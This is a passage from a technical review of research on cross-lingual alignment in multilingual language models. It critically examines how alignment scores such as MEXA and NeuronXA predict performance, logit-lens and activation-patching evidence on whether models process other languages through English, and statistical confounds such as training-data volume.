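| Position-weighted mean | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Plain mean | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Last token | 0.78 | 0.95 |

With the plain mean, which should work poorly for decoders, the two methods are equal. So NeuronXA's real strength is that it tolerates a poor choice of sentence vector. The gains with the weighted mean also come from a few models. On Belebele, NeuronXA raises the correlation from 0.61 to 0.94 for Qwen2.5 14B and from 0.72 to 0.93 for GLM 4, but only from 0.95 to 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Strong crowding in the hidden states of the Qwen models would explain the pattern, and Holmström and colleagues found such crowding in their successor, Qwen3.

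The on/off neuron vectors also matched translations better than hidden states did. On FLORES, the share of sentence pairs in well-resourced languages that matched in both directions rose only from 84% to 87% with Llama 3.1 8B. On Tatoeba, which has many similar sentences, it rose from 17% to 58%. This fits the earlier evidence that FLORES sentences are too easy to tell apart.

In a separate experiment on transfer, Huang and colleagues trained the models further on XNLI in one language and tested them in others, and did the same with a set of factual questions. The correlation between alignment scores and XNLI results was 0.93 for NeuronXA and 0.84 for MEXA. For the factual questions, it was 0.77 for NeuronXA and 0.75 for MEXA.

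### Weaker results for pairs of languages

All the studies so far compare each language with English and measure how well a model performs in that language. If alignment lets a model use what it learned in one language when it works in another, it should also predict transfer between any two languages, but there is less evidence for this.

In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six small models four worked examples in one language and then questions in another. They covered 18 languages and seven tests, and measured alignment by CKA between the plain means of the last layer's hidden states. CKA correlated with accuracy much more strongly than similarity in grammar, sound or ancestry did, though the strength of the correlation varied by test and model.

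What their accuracy figures measure is less clear. Philippy and colleagues found that the languages in which models answer best seem to be the worst ones to give examples in, with a correlation of −0.93. Their way of scoring would produce this pattern even if the language of the examples made no difference. Suppose a model's accuracy in language L is always t, whatever the examples. A language's score as a source is its average over all the other target languages, which is

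(T − t) / (n − 1)

where T is the sum of the accuracies in all n languages. The higher t is, the lower this score, so the correlation would be exactly −1. The observed figure is close to that, which suggests that accuracy depended mostly on the language of the question. CKA is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why English questions with Thai examples go much better than Thai questions with English examples.

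Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found almost no correlation between alignment and accuracy. They studied a Qwen2.5 decoder with 500 million parameters and LaBSE, an encoder of similar size trained explicitly to give translations similar vectors. They trained LaBSE on a few examples in one language and gave Qwen two worked examples in its prompt, then tested both models in other languages. They correlated accuracy with the average cosine similarity between the two languages. Over four tests the correlations averaged 0.12 for LaBSE and 0.16 for Qwen, and some were slightly negative. Lopo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training examples and still read the result as a sign that alignment is important. Correlations that low account for only 1% to 3% of the variation, so they give that reading little support.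 They are also weak evidence against the importance of alignment, because the study used a crude similarity measure and very small models.

### Spread, kinship and shared text

A high correlation across languages can come from the choice of languages. Suppose accuracy equals a constant plus b times alignment, plus random error with standard deviation e, and that alignment has standard deviation s across the languages. Then

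r² = b²s² / (b²s² + e²)

The correlation r rises with s, the spread of alignment across the languages tested, even when the relation between alignment and accuracy stays the same. If r is 0.90 for a set running from French to Tigrinya, halving s lowers it to 0.72. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, saying that tests with about ten mostly high-resource languages could not support their claims because MEXA would be high for all of them.

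A single outlying language can produce a correlation between alignment and accuracy. If the two are unrelated across 43 languages, adding one that lies k standard deviations below their mean on both makes the correlation k² / (44 + k²), which is 0.53 when k is 7. The results of Al Ali and colleagues may contain a case like this. Ministral 3 scored only about 20% on topic classification in Amharic, while Qwen3's lowest score was 63% and Gemma 3 had no such outlier. Ministral 3 also has the highest correlations and Gemma 3 the lowest. Alignment may therefore seem to predict accuracy best in the model with the most obvious failure, which could be found by testing a handful of languages.

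*Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) compared several encoder models, each trained from several random starting points. For English and French, alignment varied tenfold, from about 0.05 to 0.5, but the measure of transfer stayed between −0.1 and 0, so higher alignment brought almost no benefit. The overall correlation between alignment and transfer came largely from differences between language pairs.

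Languages are also not independent data points. Related or neighbouring languages resemble one another because of shared ancestry or contact, so each adds less evidence than an independent one would. *Computational Typology* (2025), a survey of statistical methods for comparing languages, calls this Galton's problem. These studies include many closely related languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Standard, Najdi, Mesopotamian and Egyptian Arabic have adjusted MEXA scores between 0.84 and 0.86, so they are closer to one observation than to four. If the 116 languages fell into groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 46 independent languages. This makes a correlation between alignment and performance more uncertain without necessarily changing its value.

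Shared text is probably a smaller problem. Both Belebele and SIB-200 take their texts from FLORES, and Al Ali and colleagues warn that this might raise their correlations. But the default MEXA score from FLORES correlates better with m-MMLU and m-ARC, which don't use FLORES, than with Belebele. Using the Bible instead lowers the correlation with Belebele from 0.90 to 0.85, so the shared text may add about 0.05, though the Bible's old spelling could account for some of the drop. Most of the correlations in the translation experiments also persisted when the text came from other subject areas.

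The m-MMLU and m-ARC figures have a different weakness, because these benchmarks were machine-translated. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues found that translation errors were associated with accuracy lower by whole percentage points, even after controlling for flaws in the English original and whether the model answered the English question correctly. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) documents errors in the MMLU translations from Okapi, the project behind m-MMLU. The language models that produced these translations handled the question and the answer options separately, so their grammar may not fit together. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Peter, Vilar and colleagues found translation errors in MGSM, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. These errors distorted the gaps between languages,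 as did the lack of a standard way to extract a model's final answer.

Random translation errors would lower the correlation with alignment, so the true relation could be stronger than the published one. But translation programs make more errors in languages with little training text, which also tend to have low alignment. The garbled questions lower accuracy in those languages, which raises the correlation for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that poor translations may bias their results for low-resource languages. Belebele is the safer test because humans translated it, and its correlations with default MEXA scores are lower than those of the machine-translated tests, whether MEXA is computed on FLORES or the Bible.

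### Training data as a common cause

Training on more text in a language could raise both a model's alignment and its accuracy in that language. A crude estimate of the amount of text, the language's share of Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), predicts performance well. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the logarithm of this share has a correlation of 0.86 with translation quality across 29 languages (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.94). Portuguese scored 0.89 and Fijian 0.29. This prediction requires neither access to a model's weights nor parallel text.

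The amount of training text also affects the vectors. *ALEE* (2026), a test of sentence vectors in many languages, compared 14 encoders and found that they tend to give better vectors for languages with more text in CC-100, a multilingual web collection. Zhou and colleagues compared separate models that had each learned one language from 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text. The more text the models had, the higher the CKA between them. The non-English models had not been deliberately trained on any English, so they could not have borrowed from it. Their vectors became more alike as each model got better at its own language. The same thing could happen inside a multilingual model, and alignment would then correlate with accuracy without any transfer from English.

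A partial correlation can show whether alignment carries information beyond the amount of data. If x is alignment, y is accuracy and z is the logarithm of a language's training data, it is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

Suppose alignment and accuracy have a correlation of 0.90. If the amount of training data has a correlation of 0.86 with each of them, the partial correlation between alignment and accuracy, controlling for data, is 0.62, so alignment adds a good deal to what data already predicts. If data has a correlation of 0.95 with each, the partial correlation is about −0.03, and alignment adds almost nothing. The headline correlations for MEXA, NeuronXA and the 27 variants do not control for data, so they are consistent with either case.

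Controlling for data is difficult because developers rarely publish each language's share of the training text. A language's share of Common Crawl only approximates its share of what a model saw, so the partial correlation still includes part of the effect of data. Among the models here, only Llama 2 has published language shares. Languages with equal shares of its training text have different alignment scores, which suggests that alignment carries some information beyond data share. The published correlations don't show whether those differences match differences in accuracy.

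Alignment can still predict performance if the amount of training data drives both. But the score would have to predict better than a language's share of Common Crawl, which is easy to look up. Its clear advantage over that share is that it can differ between models. The correlation doesn't show that being close to English improves a model's abilities in a language, because training data alone could produce it. Testing that claim requires changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

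## Whether English is the right language to compare with

Nearly all the scores so far compare a language with English, on the theory that models process other languages through English. That theory is disputed, which affects how to interpret a low score. If languages instead share a common representation space that is only near English, a language could be well aligned with that space and still score low when compared with English.

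### English words in the middle layers

The best-known evidence comes from Llama 2. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, showed the model four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word to translate. They used the logit lens to see which word each layer would produce. When the fifth word was *fleur*, middle layers produced the English word "flower", even though the task did not involve English, and the last layer produced the correct Chinese character.

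To get clear measurements, Wendler and colleagues chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. They also tested German, French and Russian, and added two tasks, repeating a word and filling a gap in a definition. In translation and gap-filling, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

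When the model only had to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English word. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser is the reason. All of their Chinese words had a token of their own, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. In those three languages, the English word still rose first in the repetition task. Some of the detour through English may therefore reflect how few tokens a language has in the vocabulary.

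### Translation into English, or shared concepts

One account of these results is that the model translates its input into English, works in English and translates the answer back. Another is that the middle layers hold concepts that aren't specific to any language, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because English dominated the training text. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) lists five papers that describe some version of a three-stage process, in which a model maps its input into a shared concept space, processes it there and maps the result into the output language.

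Wendler and colleagues favour the shared-concept account because the logit lens picks up only a small part of a hidden state. A model scores each candidate word by the dot product of the hidden state h with that word's output vector u. Any part of h at right angles to all the output vectors has no effect on the scores. They measured how much of h does affect them with a quantity they call token energy:

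E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u) over all output vectors) / (average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of output vectors)

In the 70-billion-parameter model, E was around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to 30% as the output switched from English to Chinese. So while the lens was producing English words, the hidden states were only about a fifth as close to the vocabulary as the vocabulary's own vectors are to one another. The hidden states therefore contained mostly something other than English words.

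Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a more English-centred account. They had four larger models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared when they decoded the hidden states. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of the words Gemma 2 wrote and 41% of those written by Aya 23, a model trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for words like "the" and "and". But the count covers only English equivalents, so it cannot show whether German words also appear while a model writes French. It also includes words with the same spelling in both languages, such as Dutch *water*.

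Schut and colleagues also tried steering, adding a vector to the hidden states to push the output towards a topic such as animals. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language and the alternative was a vector from that language. They argue that in a neutral space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on far more English may form a cleaner vector for "animals" from English sentences, which would help in a shared concept space too.

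Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether Llama 2 stores a concept separately from its language. They used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. One prompt asked for a translation of "book" from German into Italian, and the other for a translation of "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied at layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. At layers 12 to 16 it gave *limone*, Italian for lemon, and from about layer 16 it gave *libro*, Italian for book. The model had therefore determined the output language several layers before the concept.

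They then took the hidden states for one concept from prompts in several languages, averaged them and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This raised the probability of the right Chinese word, whereas it should have made the translation worse if a concept could not be separated from its language. The same happened in larger and newer models, including Aya 23 and Qwen 1.5. As a check, they averaged over different example words while keeping the languages fixed, which brought no improvement.

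The averaging result is good evidence that the model does not keep a separate version of each concept for each input language. It does not settle whether the common version is English, because the average would also have remained intact if the model had first turned every word into English. Dumas and colleagues tested simple words, mostly for things one can draw, and did not test concepts tied to one language, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

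How English a model looks also depends on the method used to measure it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares the logit lens with two alternatives. The tuned lens adjusts a middle layer's hidden state before decoding it into words, using a transformation trained to predict the final hidden state. The other method fits a probability distribution to each language's hidden states at each layer, then calculates which language a new hidden state most probably belongs to, without decoding it into words.

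On exam questions in many languages, the logit lens gave much more weight to English than the tuned lens or the clouds did. The gap between the logit lens and the clouds was widest for moderately multilingual models, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual family tested, both methods found little English. The tuned lens is weak evidence here, because Wendler and colleagues had avoided it, thinking that training it to match the final, non-English word would remove the signal they were looking for. The clouds do not have this problem, and they are more like alignment scores, since both describe where hidden states lie rather than which words they decode to.

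Together, these experiments fit the shared-concept account better, with a bias towards English that weakens as the languages in the training data become more balanced. English is therefore a good language to compare with for Llama 2, but a less certain choice for newer multilingual models.

### Predicting translation quality with and without English

Translation between two languages other than English provides a different test. If models translate through English, the quality of a Thai-to-Swahili translation should depend on how well each language is aligned with English, and little on how well Thai and Swahili are aligned with each other. Al Ali and colleagues checked this with their three models and 44 languages.

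They first scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a human reference. The table shows the best correlations they found between chrF and each kind of alignment, for a fixed target language and averaged over targets. It also shows the best weighted mix of the two kinds of alignment and the weight it gives to direct alignment.

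| Model | Source with English | Source with target | Best mix | Weight of source with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, base | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 20% |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Gemma 3, base | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 72% |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 64% |
| Ministral 3, base | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0% |
| Ministral 3, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0% |

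Alignment with English does better than direct alignment in five of the six rows, and adding direct alignment barely helps for Qwen3 or Ministral 3. But for Gemma 3, the best mix relies mostly on direct alignment and raises the correlation by about 0.05. Gemma 3 was also the best translator of the three, and its results give the least support to the idea that models go through English.

These figures leave out the alignment between English and the target language because it is constant for a fixed target. Scores in chrF can't be compared across targets because they depend on the writing system. Gemma 3 averages 62 when translating into English but only 22 into Chinese, where each character carries more information.

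Al Ali and colleagues therefore devised a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the amount by which seeing the source sentence x raises the probability of the translation y:

PMI(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

Both terms are average log-probabilities per token, calculated by the model under test. The prompt for p(y | x) contains five example translations and the source sentence, while the prompt for p(y) contains only the target-language side of the same five examples. If a translation averages −0.5 with the source sentence and −2.5 without it, the PMI is 2. If the model ignored the source, the two numbers would be about equal and the PMI would be near 0. Subtracting the second term removes much of the difference in how easy languages are to predict.

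Within a fixed target language, PMI correlated with chrF at about 0.96 in the base versions of Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. PMI was much less reliable in instruction-tuned models, and the correlation was 0.26 for instruction-tuned Gemma 3 on FLORES. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that this model may have seen the FLORES sentences in training.

With PMI they could compare all 1,892 ordered pairs of the 44 languages at once. For each pair, they calculated

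α × A(source, English) + β × A(English, target) + (1 − α − β) × A(source, target)

where A is an alignment score, and searched for the weights that gave the highest correlation with PMI. The best correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.91. The weight on direct alignment was zero or close to it, and never above 12%. When they applied the same weights to translations from BOUQuET, a collection with different subject matter, most of the correlations held up. The weakest, for the base Gemma 3, fell from 0.68 to 0.56.

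Al Ali and colleagues count the near-zero weight as new evidence that models use English as a pivot, but there are at least two other explanations. FLORES sentences are translations from English, so when Thai is compared with Swahili, both sentences may contain translators' errors, while a comparison with English involves only one translation. That makes direct alignment a noisier measurement. The English scores may also work because they measure how well the model handles each language separately. Translating well requires reading the source and writing the target, and direct alignment mixes those abilities with how closely the two languages are related and whether they share a script. A useful control would be to replace English with German or Chinese. If either worked as well, the result would be little evidence of a special role for English.

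The outcome reversed for closely related languages. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the search with seven pairs: Czech–Slovak, Spanish–Catalan, Afrikaans–Dutch, Latvian–Lithuanian, Turkish–Azerbaijani, Danish–Norwegian and Urdu–Hindi. They call the pairs mutually intelligible, which overstates how well Latvian and Lithuanian speakers understand each other. In the base versions of the three models, the weight on direct alignment was 84% to 88%. Direct alignment makes sense here, since going from Czech to Slovak through English would lose information needlessly.

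But seven pairs, counted in both directions, give only 14 data points. With so few, even unrelated quantities show a correlation beyond ±0.53 about one time in twenty. For Qwen3 and Ministral 3, the best direct score was an average cosine, which is the same in both directions, so it takes only seven different values. The search also covered many combinations of weights and alignment measures. Related languages share tokens, which may distort PMI as well. The reversal is plausible, but it needs a test with dozens of pairs.

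### Models that lean towards other languages

If the middle layers lean towards whichever language dominated training, a model trained on a different mix should lean towards a different language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama 2's training text was 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of Japanese and English.

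On tasks with Japanese answers, the logit lens showed English in Llama 2's middle layers and a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow's. In LLM-jp, English was almost absent when the whole task was in Japanese. Its middle layers favoured Japanese when the answer was in Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, and English when the answer was in French. An alignment profile of Chinese against English would understate how well LLM-jp connects Chinese to what it has learned in Japanese.

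Li and colleagues asked whether English was a special reference and calculated cosines for other language pairs. In Gemma, the cosine was 0.68 for Italian and French and 0.67 for German and French, close to the 0.72 for English and German. They concluded that German or French could serve as the baseline instead.

Such a baseline would miss some of what Li and colleagues found. Azerbaijani and Turkmen, two related Turkic languages, scored 0.51 with each other, higher than any of the four pairs that combined a high-resource language with a low-resource one, including German with Silesian at 0.48. Li and colleagues also paired each reference language with different languages, so they did not establish that the ranking would stay the same if German replaced English.

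A common space can also form without any English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained one more on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They analyzed the models with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's feed-forward steps using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured how evenly each feature was active across languages, using the entropy of the languages' shares of the text sequences that activate it. The rescaled score runs from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature equally active in all of them.

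The average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again at the end, whatever the share of English. In the model without English, it peaked at layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues call this an architectural property, which is a strong claim to base on one small model without English. Their four-layer models did not show the rise and fall, so depth matters too. Sharing features between languages is also different from having similar sentence vectors. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a model can only connect languages through English, and it leaves no obvious reference language for a model like the one trained on four equal parts.

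One can also choose the reference language by measuring which language aligns best with the others. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, calculated MEXA scores between all pairs of seven programming languages in two Llama-based models. C# aligned best with the others overall, but the best partner varied by language and was JavaScript for Python and PHP. When the same models translated code, however, the logit lens showed mostly English words in the middle layers. The alignment comparison did not include English, and many programming keywords are English words anyway.

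Evidence from prompting is less direct. Philippy and colleagues found that English was the worst language for worked examples in about 16% of their experiments, and that the question's own language was the best in about 24%. Their seven tests covered between 7 and 18 languages each, so if the language of the examples made no difference, any given language would be the worst, or the best, about 9% of the time. English was therefore the worst choice nearly twice as often as expected by chance, and the question's own language was the best nearly three times as often. But a language can be a poor choice for examples and still be a good reference for measurement, so this result is only weak evidence against comparing with English.

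### Measuring a language's links to all the others

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a reference. They place sentences from 31 languages in one space and look at the ten nearest neighbours of each sentence. Their interlingual local overlap score, or ILO, combines two numbers for each language. The bridge score B is the share of its sentences whose neighbours include at least five other languages. The reachability score R is the share of the other languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its sentences. The combination is the harmonic mean:

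ILO = 2BR / (B + R)

Suppose 40% of the Javanese sentences have neighbours from at least five other languages, and 24 of the 30 other languages appear among their neighbours. Then the bridge score B is 0.4, reachability R is 0.8 and ILO is 0.53. Reachability is easy to satisfy because one sentence with one neighbour from a language is enough, so with 997 sentences per language, ILO will depend mostly on the bridge score.

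ILO counts a language's links to Indonesian or Hindi as well as to English. Its weakness is that it counts a neighbour whether or not that neighbour is a translation. If a model's vectors were so poor that sentences from all languages were mixed at random, the ten neighbours would typically come from about eight other languages, so ILO would be close to its maximum while MEXA would be close to 0. ILO also depends on which languages are in the pool, since adding five languages related to Javanese would make it easier for Javanese to pass.

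Wilie and colleagues measured how ILO changed when they trained Llama 3.1 on mathematics problems in a single language. The average score dropped from the fourth layer on. When they repeated the training with the first eight layers frozen, ILO stayed near its original level and the model did better in other languages. Accuracy in Bengali fell from 11.6% to 6.4% after ordinary training on English problems, but rose to 18.8% with the early layers frozen. Accuracy in English was almost the same under both methods. Freezing layers protects many things besides neighbourhoods, so the gain cannot be attributed to ILO alone. Wilie and colleagues say that their score does not predict transfer, although Holmström and colleagues later found that a version of it ranked models by transfer better than the other measures they tried.

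All of these objections matter little to the ranking if a language's alignment with English rises and falls with its alignment to the other languages. Al Ali and colleagues tested this in Qwen3 by correlating each language's score against English with its average score against all the other languages. The correlation was 0.92 for ANC and 0.95 for retrieval with the position-weighted mean, and 0.996 for retrieval with the English one-word prompt. The last figure is unsurprising because that prompt puts every sentence inside an English request.

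Other variants agreed much less, with correlations of 0.60 for average cosine with the weighted mean and 0.55 for retrieval with the plain mean. The figures also come from one model family, and an average over more than 40 languages hides the links that a comparison with English is likely to miss, such as the one between Azerbaijani and Turkmen. English is an adequate reference for a rough ranking of many languages in a model like Qwen3, if the measure is one of the better ones. When a particular low-resource language does better or worse than expected, it is worth also comparing it with its nearest well-resourced relative to find out why.

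### Knowledge that should differ between languages

Whichever language is the reference, a model gets a higher alignment score for treating a sentence and its translation alike, but some questions should have different answers in different languages. Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The answer is April. In Llama 2, the middle layers favoured nine, for September, when American schools start, and the correct answer appeared only in the last layers. The wrong answer appeared at one layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp. This is one example from a small set of questions, but it shows how similarity to English can bring an English-speaking country's facts with it.

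In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) ran a larger experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They applied four methods that bring other languages closer to English, through extra training or by adjusting the hidden states as the model runs. They measured general knowledge with Global MMLU, whose answers are the same everywhere, and local knowledge with BLEnD, which asks about everyday life in different places. They removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the place from the language.

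All four methods raised average accuracy on general knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but lowered it on local questions. Training the model to prefer answers in the language of the question raised accuracy on general knowledge by 1.9 points and lowered it on local questions by 3.4. Ordinary training on translated instructions, which encourages alignment only indirectly, lowered accuracy on local questions the least.

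The changes are small, and the test assumes that each language corresponds to one country. Han and colleagues scored Spanish answers by what is correct for Spain, so a model that gave the right answer for Mexico would be marked wrong. The experiment also compares one model before and after an intervention, so it does not imply that well-aligned languages do worse on local questions than poorly aligned ones. The opposite is more likely, since a large amount of Greek training text would improve both Greek alignment and knowledge of Greece.

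Han and colleagues also found that interventions worked best in the middle layers for shared knowledge and in deeper layers for local answers. A MEXA score taken as the maximum over layers usually comes from the middle layers, which matter least for local answers.

The tests used to validate alignment scores have the same limitation. FLORES sentences and Belebele passages were originally written in English, and m-MMLU and m-ARC are translations of English exams. A model could match every Greek sentence in FLORES to its English original, answer translated exam questions well and still give an American emergency number to someone asking in Greek. The high correlations between alignment and accuracy are therefore evidence of how well a model carries English-language content into other languages. They have not been checked on topics that speakers of those languages know and ask about but English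 text rarely covers.

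## What happens when English hidden states are swapped in

The correlations across languages leave open whether poor alignment causes errors, because a shortage of training text could lower both alignment and accuracy. To investigate this, researchers can compare the questions a model gets right and wrong within one language, where the amount of training text does not vary. They can also change the hidden states and see whether the answers change. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) did both in *Can you map it to English?*.

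### Scoring a single question

MEXA gives one score for a whole set of sentences. Ravisankar and colleagues needed a score for each test question, so they devised the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI) for multiple-choice questions that exist in two languages. In their example, the English premise is "I am a cat" and the endings are "Meow" and "Woof". The French version has "Je suis un chat", "Miaou" and "Ouaf". They join the premise to each ending, which gives two English texts and two French ones, and use the last token's hidden state at a given layer as the vector for each text.

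DALI is 1 if both cosines between matching texts are higher than both cosines between mismatched texts, and 0 otherwise. The strict version also requires the matching cosines to be higher than the cosines between different texts in the same language. With the invented numbers below, the question passes DALI but fails the strict version.

| Texts compared | Relation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| cat + Meow, chat + Miaou | Matching | 0.90 |
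| cat + Woof, chat + Ouaf | Matching | 0.88 |
| cat + Meow, chat + Ouaf | Mismatched | 0.85 |
| cat + Woof, chat + Miaou | Mismatched | 0.86 |
| cat + Meow, cat + Woof | Same language | 0.95 |
| chat + Miaou, chat + Ouaf | Same language | 0.94 |

Ravisankar and colleagues' printed formula for DALI is slightly looser than this description, because it compares each English text with the wrong French endings but not each French text with the wrong English endings.

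They added the strict version because a question with two options has few wrong pairings for the correct ones to outscore. If the cosines were random numbers, such a question would pass DALI one time in six and the strict version one time in fifteen. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1, 92.9% of the Hindi questions in a story-completion test passed DALI, but only 64.9% passed the strict version.

Some questions that pass only the looser test may reflect real alignment, though Ravisankar and colleagues treat them as false positives. For each question, the two texts in the same language share the whole premise and differ only in a short ending, so their cosine similarity is bound to be high. A model that marks French by adding a constant vector to the representation of every French text could match each ending to its translation and still fail the stricter test.

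They also used a third measure, which applies the MEXA rule to the test's own premises and so gives a result for each question.

### Right and wrong answers within one language

The experiment used the 8-billion-parameter versions of Aya 23, Llama 3.1 base and Llama 3.1 Instruct. The tests were Belebele, XStoryCloze and XCOPA. In XStoryCloze, the model has to pick the right one of two endings to a short story, and in XCOPA, the likelier of two causes or effects of an event.

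Ravisankar and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in English, and split them by whether the model also answered correctly in the other language. For each measure, they found the layer where the most questions counted as aligned and compared the two groups at that layer. The table shows the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 on Belebele. Each figure is the percentage of questions that were aligned in the group answered correctly in both languages, minus the percentage in the other group. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference.

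| Language | Questions wrong only in this language | DALI | Strict DALI | MEXA on premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 135 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Italian | 148 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| French | 115 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 11.9† |
| German | 137 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 14.4† |
| Portuguese | 109 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 7.2 |
| Thai | 241 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Hindi | 257 | 8.3† | 0.4 | 6.8† |

The other two tests produced 33 comparisons for this model. The questions answered correctly in both languages were better aligned in 30 of them, and the difference was significant in eight. Only one or two would be significant by chance if alignment and accuracy were unrelated, so the two are associated. Ravisankar and colleagues call the association strong, which is generous. The gaps in the table average 5.4 points, five of the eight significant results are for Hindi, and only one comes from the strict version. The three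 measures also use the same questions, so the 33 comparisons are not independent.

Some of the results are not statistically significant because the samples are small. With only 109 Portuguese errors, a gap has to reach about 8.5 points to be significant if around half the questions are aligned.

Comparing questions within a language controls for differences in training text, but not for differences between the questions. A rare Hindi word or a careless translation can make a question both poorly aligned and hard to answer. The poor alignment would then result from the difficulty rather than cause the error.

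### Copying an English state into an Italian question

To test for causation, Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching on the questions the model got right in English but wrong in another language. For an Italian question, they did the following.

1. Give the model the English version, with the options labelled by letter and the prompt ending in "Answer:". Save the hidden state of one token at the end of the prompt, at one layer.
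2. Give the model the Italian version. When the computation reaches the same layer, overwrite the hidden state of the corresponding token with the saved English one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and check whether the correct letter now has the highest score. If it does, the answer has flipped.
4. Repeat for every layer.

The experiment tested swaps at two tokens, the colon after "Answer" and the space that follows it. With 32 layers, this takes 64 runs per question, so the experiment covered only the base version of Llama 3.1 and languages that model officially supports.

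An English state that encodes only the answer "B" would correct any question whose answer is B. The control therefore used the English state from an unrelated question with the same correct letter. If a question's own English state corrects it but the unrelated one does not, the question's own state must have contributed something more specific than the letter.

Italian had 148 such errors on Belebele. When the researchers patched the final space, states from the first 15 layers or so changed few answers, and the effect rose sharply from layer 16. At the last layer nearly every answer flipped, which is uninformative because the model is then producing the output of the English run. When they patched the colon, the number of flipped answers jumped at layer 14 and became small again in the late layers, probably because the final space had already received the relevant information from the colon.

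At layer 14, patching the colon flipped 68.9% of the errors (102 questions). Of these, 61 (41.2% of all errors) flipped only with the matching English question. The other 41 also flipped with the unrelated question, so they may reflect only the answer letter. The remaining 46 errors did not flip. Other languages gave similar results.

### The English state also brings an answer

The experiment does not fully support Ravisankar and colleagues' conclusion that misalignment in the middle layers is "primarily responsible" for wrong answers in languages other than English.

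The experiment used only English states from runs that ended in the right answer. One example question asks how people usually fence, and the answer is "in a duel format". If the English state at layer 14 already contains that answer, copying it will correct the Italian run whatever caused the Italian error. The control, which copies the state from an unrelated question, does not rule this out, because that state contains a different answer even if the answer letter is the same.

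*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) suggests that this is what happens. The study took Belebele questions that a model got right in one language and wrong in another, and replaced the hidden state at the colon after "Answer". In Gemma 3 4B, patching in a state from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A state from a different question gave 26%, about the rate of guessing. Between the same two layers, the share of patched runs that gave the same answer as the run the state came from rose from 30% to 80%.

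They repeated the experiment with the base version of Llama 3.1, the model in the Italian test. Question-specific content began to transfer at layer 14, the same layer where the Italian flips jumped. The state need not contain a finished answer, because a good summary of the question would lead the model to the same answer. But swapping in one well-chosen vector at the end of a prompt can evidently supply most of what the model needs, and this is a much larger change than moving an Italian representation closer to English.

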